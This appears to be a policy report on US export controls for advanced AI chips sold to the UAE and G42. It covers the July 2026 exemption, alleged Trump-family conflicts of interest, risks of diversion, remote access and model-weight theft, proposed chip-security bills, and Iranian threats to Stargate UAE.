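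Before any chips arrive, Washington has most of the advantage, although the UAE can bargain with its $1.4 trillion investment pledge, which Lawfare described as leverage for getting better treatment under the diffusion rule or getting rid of the rule. Once the chips are running, either government can hurt the other. The United States can cut off further shipments, and the UAE can freeze its investments, go back to Chinese suppliers or, in the extreme case, try to seize the chips. American companies with customers and equipment in Abu Dhabi would also suffer in a dispute and would presumably lobby against one.

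One argument for selling is that chips age quickly. At 500,000 a year, the campus would take five years to fill with 2.5 million chips, and by then the first ones would be several generations behind. The UAE would have to keep buying to stay near the front, which would give Washington continuing leverage over it. This is the most persuasive reply to the fear of dependence, but it works only if American officials are willing to stop deliveries and nobody else sells a good substitute.

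The July rule made that leverage harder to use, since officials no longer receive applications from G42 that they could refuse or approve with conditions. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that G42's licenses had been contentious, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers, and that a former Commerce Department official said there would no longer be room for that debate inside the administration. BIS can still rewrite its own rule, and the April 2027 deadline gives it another chance to bargain with G42. But stopping chip shipments already under way would be a bigger diplomatic step than delaying an application.

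### What Washington got for the July 2026 rule

BIS cited five reasons in the Federal Register: the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, its status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, decades of cooperation against Iran and its allied militias, the UAE's place as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment. On diversion, BIS credited the UAE with a working system of trade controls and noted that BIS keeps its own export control officer in the country.

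Most of this was already in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced only that the UAE had "reaffirmed" its May 2025 promise of matching investments. The help against Iran was new. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, Emirati officials used it when they approached the White House directly after the operation began, and they pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major defense partner in 2016. They also indicated that G42 planned to become a US company with mostly American owners.

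In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, published by Just Security in August, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) thought the administration had given away control over computing power, possibly one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, for very little. They found it unclear what the United States had received in return, and saw no new security commitments from the UAE and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. They acknowledged that American ownership of G42 would improve oversight, and that Washington might hope to secure an influential partner while its other relationships in the region were strained. They expected Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment.

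The UAE is also the only country in group A:5 that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments coordinate their restrictions on sensitive goods. According to a Politico report that Warren cited in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the administration overruled Commerce's career staff, who had recommended against the upgrade to that group.

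Rewarding a wartime partner is normal for a government and may encourage others to help next time, but it doesn't address the risk that the license requirement was meant to manage. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, called the UAE a great partner on Iran but doubted that this meant it had "demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure". Washington may have obtained promises that it has not published. In August, Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks asked Commerce for the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls, and for the specific changes in Emirati conduct that justified the decision.

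### World Liberty Financial and MGX

The two representatives also asked whether the Trump family's business interests had played a part. Donald Trump Jr. and Eric Trump co-founded World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of it days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to the representatives' letter (Office of Congresswoman Kamlager-Dove, 2026). The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later. House Oversight Democrats say the price was $500 million, paid through a firm called Aryam, with a first installment of $250 million. Press reports put the Trump family's share at about $187 million. Warren has used a figure of $263 million for the president himself, citing his financial disclosure.

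MGX's connection comes from a separate transaction, in which it used USD1, a stablecoin issued by World Liberty, to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, here one dollar. The issuer takes in real dollars for the tokens and can earn interest on those dollars. At 4 percent interest, $2 billion of USD1 would bring in about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation. Then, in July 2026, BIS promised to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX.

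The claim that the money influenced the policy is an inference based mainly on timing. Sheikh Tahnoon bought the stake in January 2025, the chip agreement followed in May, G42's first large approval came in November and the exemption came the next July. Kamlager-Dove said it "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". But Sheikh Tahnoon had lobbied for chips for years before buying the stake, and Saudi Arabia's Humain received an approval of the same size on the same day as G42. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, found no evidence in the rule that the World Liberty dealings had influenced Commerce. The charge is harder to dismiss for the July decision, when only the UAE received the upgrade, reportedly over the objections of career staff, and MGX received its unexplained promise.

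The White House has denied any conflict of interest. When House Democrats asked Helberg about the stake, he called the UAE an "incredibly important partner" and investor, according to a report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified in July 2026 that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty's representatives or the president's family. He did not answer when asked whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had done so.

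Warren called for both men to testify before the Senate Banking Committee and urged Congress not to pass cryptocurrency legislation that lets the president and his family keep profiting from the industry. In August she asked Lutnick for any analysis his department had done of the risk that people linked to China's military or intelligence agencies could use G42's chips. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks asked him to provide, by September 2, 2026, the memoranda and intelligence assessments behind the upgrade, including any record of dissent.

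## Whether the safeguards can hold: smuggling, remote use, theft and attack

The case for supplying G42 depends on the chips staying in the UAE and being used only by approved customers. Smugglers could ship the chips to China, a Chinese company could rent them remotely, thieves could copy the models running on them, or Iran could attack the data centers. A safeguard against one of these threats often does little against the others.

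### Diversion

Big AI systems are fairly easy to count. If G42 put all 35,000 GPUs approved in November 2025 in one building, an inspector would expect to find about 486 racks and could check their serial numbers against Nvidia's records. The inspector could also check the electricity meter, since removing 50 racks would cut the building's draw at full load by 7 megawatts, or about a tenth. Nobody can run checks like these on loose chips or single servers that have passed through several resellers.

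This supports David Sacks's view that diversion from a large Emirati data center is a manageable problem. But smugglers can get chips elsewhere. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, describes pervasive smuggling networks that the US government has struggled to stop. In January 2025 Reuters cited a source saying that organized smuggling of AI chips to China had been traced to countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. That is thin evidence about traders in the UAE, and it doesn't implicate G42. In November 2026 BIS named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but not the UAE, as countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

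China's demand for smuggled chips depends on what it can buy legally. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy some chips directly, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. But the administration's stated policy still bars sales of the most advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as David Feith noted in June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute. The GB300 is a Blackwell chip, so G42 can now order without a license the kind of hardware that Chinese companies can't legally buy.

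Under a licensing system, BIS can investigate a buyer before it approves a sale and send an officer to check on the goods afterwards. When Commerce approved G42's 35,000 chips, it promised that BIS would monitor compliance, according to Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025). The July 2026 exemption removed the check before shipment. BIS can still inspect afterwards if it has the staff, but its chief had described enforcement as understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026).

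### Remote access

The chip controls began as limits on the movement of goods. A company that rents computing power sends in data and instructions and gets back results, while the chip stays in place under the same owner. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on American chips in another country without anyone exporting a chip to the developer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that a seller needs a license to supply advanced chips to any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever that company operates. For example, a seller would need a license to supply 1,000 GB300s to a Chinese technology firm's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi. The guidance did not address whether the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a local data center.

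Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised sellers to trace who ultimately owns each buyer. BIS's guidance allowed "bona fide operators of data centers" to keep using chips they already had, but did not define the phrase (Holland & Knight, 2026).

License conditions had covered some of the gap in the UAE. In August 2026 Leber and colleagues warned that the July rule had removed the limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centers, because BIS had imposed those limits through licenses that G42 no longer needed. BIS restored at least some of the limits three months later.

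The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It still regulates the chip and not the rental, but it makes the license depend on who will use the chip. A seller anywhere in the world needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that means a combined TPP (speed times bit length) of more than 12 million. At 60,000 per GPU, the limit works out like this:

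- 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300 GPUs
- 200 ÷ 72 per rack ≈ 2.8 racks

A data center that served Chinese companies with even three full racks would trigger the requirement. Operators can't avoid it by splitting the work among sites, because BIS adds together data centers that share resources over a network. G42 also couldn't avoid it by buying chips for an American customer and later reassigning them to a Chinese one, because the rule covers changes in use.

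The control is in Part 744 of the EAR, and being on the approved-entity list does not exempt G42 from that part. On that reading, the rule applies to G42, so the warning from Leber and colleagues is now partly out of date.

The license requirement leaves some gaps. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses posts on a social network, although the chips that run them can also train other models. Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The requirement applies only if the seller knows about the Chinese customer, so BIS also ordered chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers' ownership.

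The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes limits on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how companies use computing power over time. Inspecting a shipment once at customs doesn't show how the chips will be used later, because a data center's customers can change what they are doing from day to day, and usually only the operator is in a position to notice. In Abu Dhabi, that operator is often G42. Semafor reported in October 2025 that the company screens its customers and watches for swings in computing use that might mean someone is training a very large model. These checks are sensible, but American officials need a way to find out whether G42 acts on what it sees.

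The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has to enforce a rule it did not write, which is unusual. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

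The November rule also formally rescinded the AI diffusion rule, whose worldwide requirement BIS had used in July to keep the most powerful chips under license in the UAE. It is unclear whether the UAE's license requirement survives. The November rule's summary doesn't mention the UAE, but it presents the new country requirements as an addition to the current ones, which suggests that the requirement does survive. If it has lapsed, G42's April 2027 deadline matters much less.

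### Theft of model weights

To run a model at Stargate UAE, OpenAI would have to put a copy of the model's weights on servers there. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. OpenAI could reduce the risk of theft by keeping its newest models in the United States and running older ones in Abu Dhabi, but then its Emirati customers would get less than Ellison described.

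Model weights are much easier to move than chips. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Copying them leaves the originals and the hardware in place, so an inspector counting racks would not detect the theft. The thief would get the result of months of training on thousands of chips, and would need far fewer chips to run the model than OpenAI needed to train it.

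The diffusion rule created an export classification for the weights of advanced models, which could have given BIS some control over where companies sent them. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule removed this classification. BIS had never enforced it, so the change removed only a potential safeguard.

The US and UAE governments have promised a high standard of protection but have not made clear what it is. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the May 2025 framework as "a new global benchmark for securing AI models, semiconductors and data". The best outside look at an actual site is in *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank whose researchers toured a G42 data center. Representatives of G42 and Microsoft told the researchers that the center's security matched typical American commercial standards, and the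 researchers found no evidence to the contrary. But they doubted whether commercial security in either the UAE or the United States would be enough against state-sponsored attackers as AI improves.

A building in Abu Dhabi might be as well protected as one in Texas, and a capable intelligence agency might get into both. But after a breach, American investigators can get a warrant in Texas, while in Abu Dhabi they would need the cooperation of a government whose national security adviser chairs G42. Leber and colleagues argue that the July rule made this worse by reducing Washington's visibility and legal authority. Keeping Chinese staff and equipment out of the building also wouldn't protect OpenAI's model weights from the Emirati state if it ever decided it wanted them.

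### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42's answer to most of these concerns is its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). Public accounts by G42 and Semafor describe these controls:

- G42 restricts who can enter the buildings and who can log in to the systems, and it screens staff, customers and visitors. It does not allow Chinese nationals to work at the data centers.
- The servers are physically separate from the security cameras, cooling and other building systems, so an intruder who gets into one of those can't easily reach the models.
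- All the hardware comes from Western countries, to avoid hidden Chinese access.
- Data encryption follows FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for encryption modules that a newer version has since replaced.
- G42 continuously monitors and logs activity, and separates regulated chips from its other systems.

G42 also cites the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls written for US federal computer systems. An organization normally picks a set of controls from the catalog based on how much harm a breach would do, and an assessor then tests them. G42 doesn't specify which set it uses, name an outside auditor or give any test results.

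It is also unclear who approved the RTE. When G42 won its license in November 2025, it called the RTE "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, and elsewhere it said it developed the RTE under the guidance of both governments. These statements indicate serious American involvement, but they are not a published certification. In March 2026 the State Department acknowledged G42's "progress" on the RTE, which suggests that some of the work was unfinished four months after the license.

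By February 2026 G42 had also announced plans to verify where its chips are, give officials a continuous view of where and how they are used, and track computing work with cryptographic records. If American officials could see those records directly, they would no longer have to take G42's word for who was using the chips. Jacob Helberg of the State Department said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026) places his praise at a congressional hearing in February. G42 had not yet shown that the planned system worked.

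### Whether the conditions still bind

The November 2025 license made G42's security measures a condition of getting the chips. The company can now buy more without a license, and Leber and colleagues argue that those shipments will come without the conditions Commerce imposed on earlier ones. Part 750 of the EAR generally releases buyers and sellers from license conditions once the same goods no longer need a license, so BIS may also have ended its security terms for the first 35,000 chips when it wrote the exemption.

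Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, argued in July 2026 that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). When G42 announced its monitoring plan, he had said that trust and verification must be "engineered directly into the compute layer". A system built that way would keep working whether or not a license required it. After the July rule, G42 said it remained committed to "maintaining rigorous safeguards".

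G42 has good reasons to keep that promise for now. It needs BIS to renew its approval by April 6, 2027, and it wants American investors. It could lose both over a scandal. It also has security obligations to Microsoft under their 2024 agreement, and presumably to OpenAI. But a private contract protects the company that signed it, and Microsoft could agree to relax its terms without asking Congress or BIS. The May 2025 framework may also contain binding security terms.

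The critics are right that BIS gave up its simplest way of enforcing the RTE, but G42 may still have kept every control in place, as Al Kaissi says. An independent audit could show that, and G42 could commission one without waiting for the US government to ask.

### The chip-security bills

Congress could make some of these checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that their chips stay in authorized locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Companies could do this by timing a chip's reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,000 kilometers away, since the signal has to travel both ways. If the server were in Abu Dhabi, such a reply would show that the chip was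 not in China.

Location checks would help most with small shipments that pass through resellers. They would add less at a large campus, where an inspector can count the racks, and they can't detect a Chinese customer who rents the chips in Abu Dhabi or a thief who copies a model there.

A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS control access to American chips over a network, as well as their sale or transfer. The House passed it in January 2026. The November rule partly overlaps with the bill, but BIS can rewrite its rule at any time, as it did with G42's license requirement. A law would also give BIS clearer authority over data centers that already have all the chips they need and so would be less affected by a ban on future exports.

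In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills while the Chip Security Act was still moving through Congress. In November supporters of tighter controls were still trying to add them to the 2027 defense authorization act, the annual defense policy bill. Neither the location checks nor the remote-access powers had become law by then. Chatham House doubts that controls on hardware alone can stop China from developing advanced AI.

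### Attack from the air

In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran was firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, in retaliation for US and Israeli airstrikes. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE by name in April. They released a video with a map that they said showed the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had already come under attack.

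Six people told Reuters that by September the UAE was quietly revising its plans. Four of them expected a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile campus. Officials were considering underground construction, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and air defenses with interceptors and jamming equipment. They were also thinking about putting the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan or what the changes would cost.

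G42 replied that work was going as planned and that the project's details were under "continuous review" for security and resilience. Both accounts could be true, because Reuters' sources expected the first phase to continue at its original site with some added protection. But Stargate UAE, the part OpenAI is supposed to use, would then remain a large target near an air base. Hardening may limit the damage from a drone, but an attacker can also shut down a data center by hitting its power lines, cooling or network cables.

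Spreading the later phases across the country would limit how much one strike could destroy. It would also make diversion harder to police, because inspectors would have to track many sites, some of them underground or inside mountains. The military sites would probably be the hardest for American inspectors to visit.
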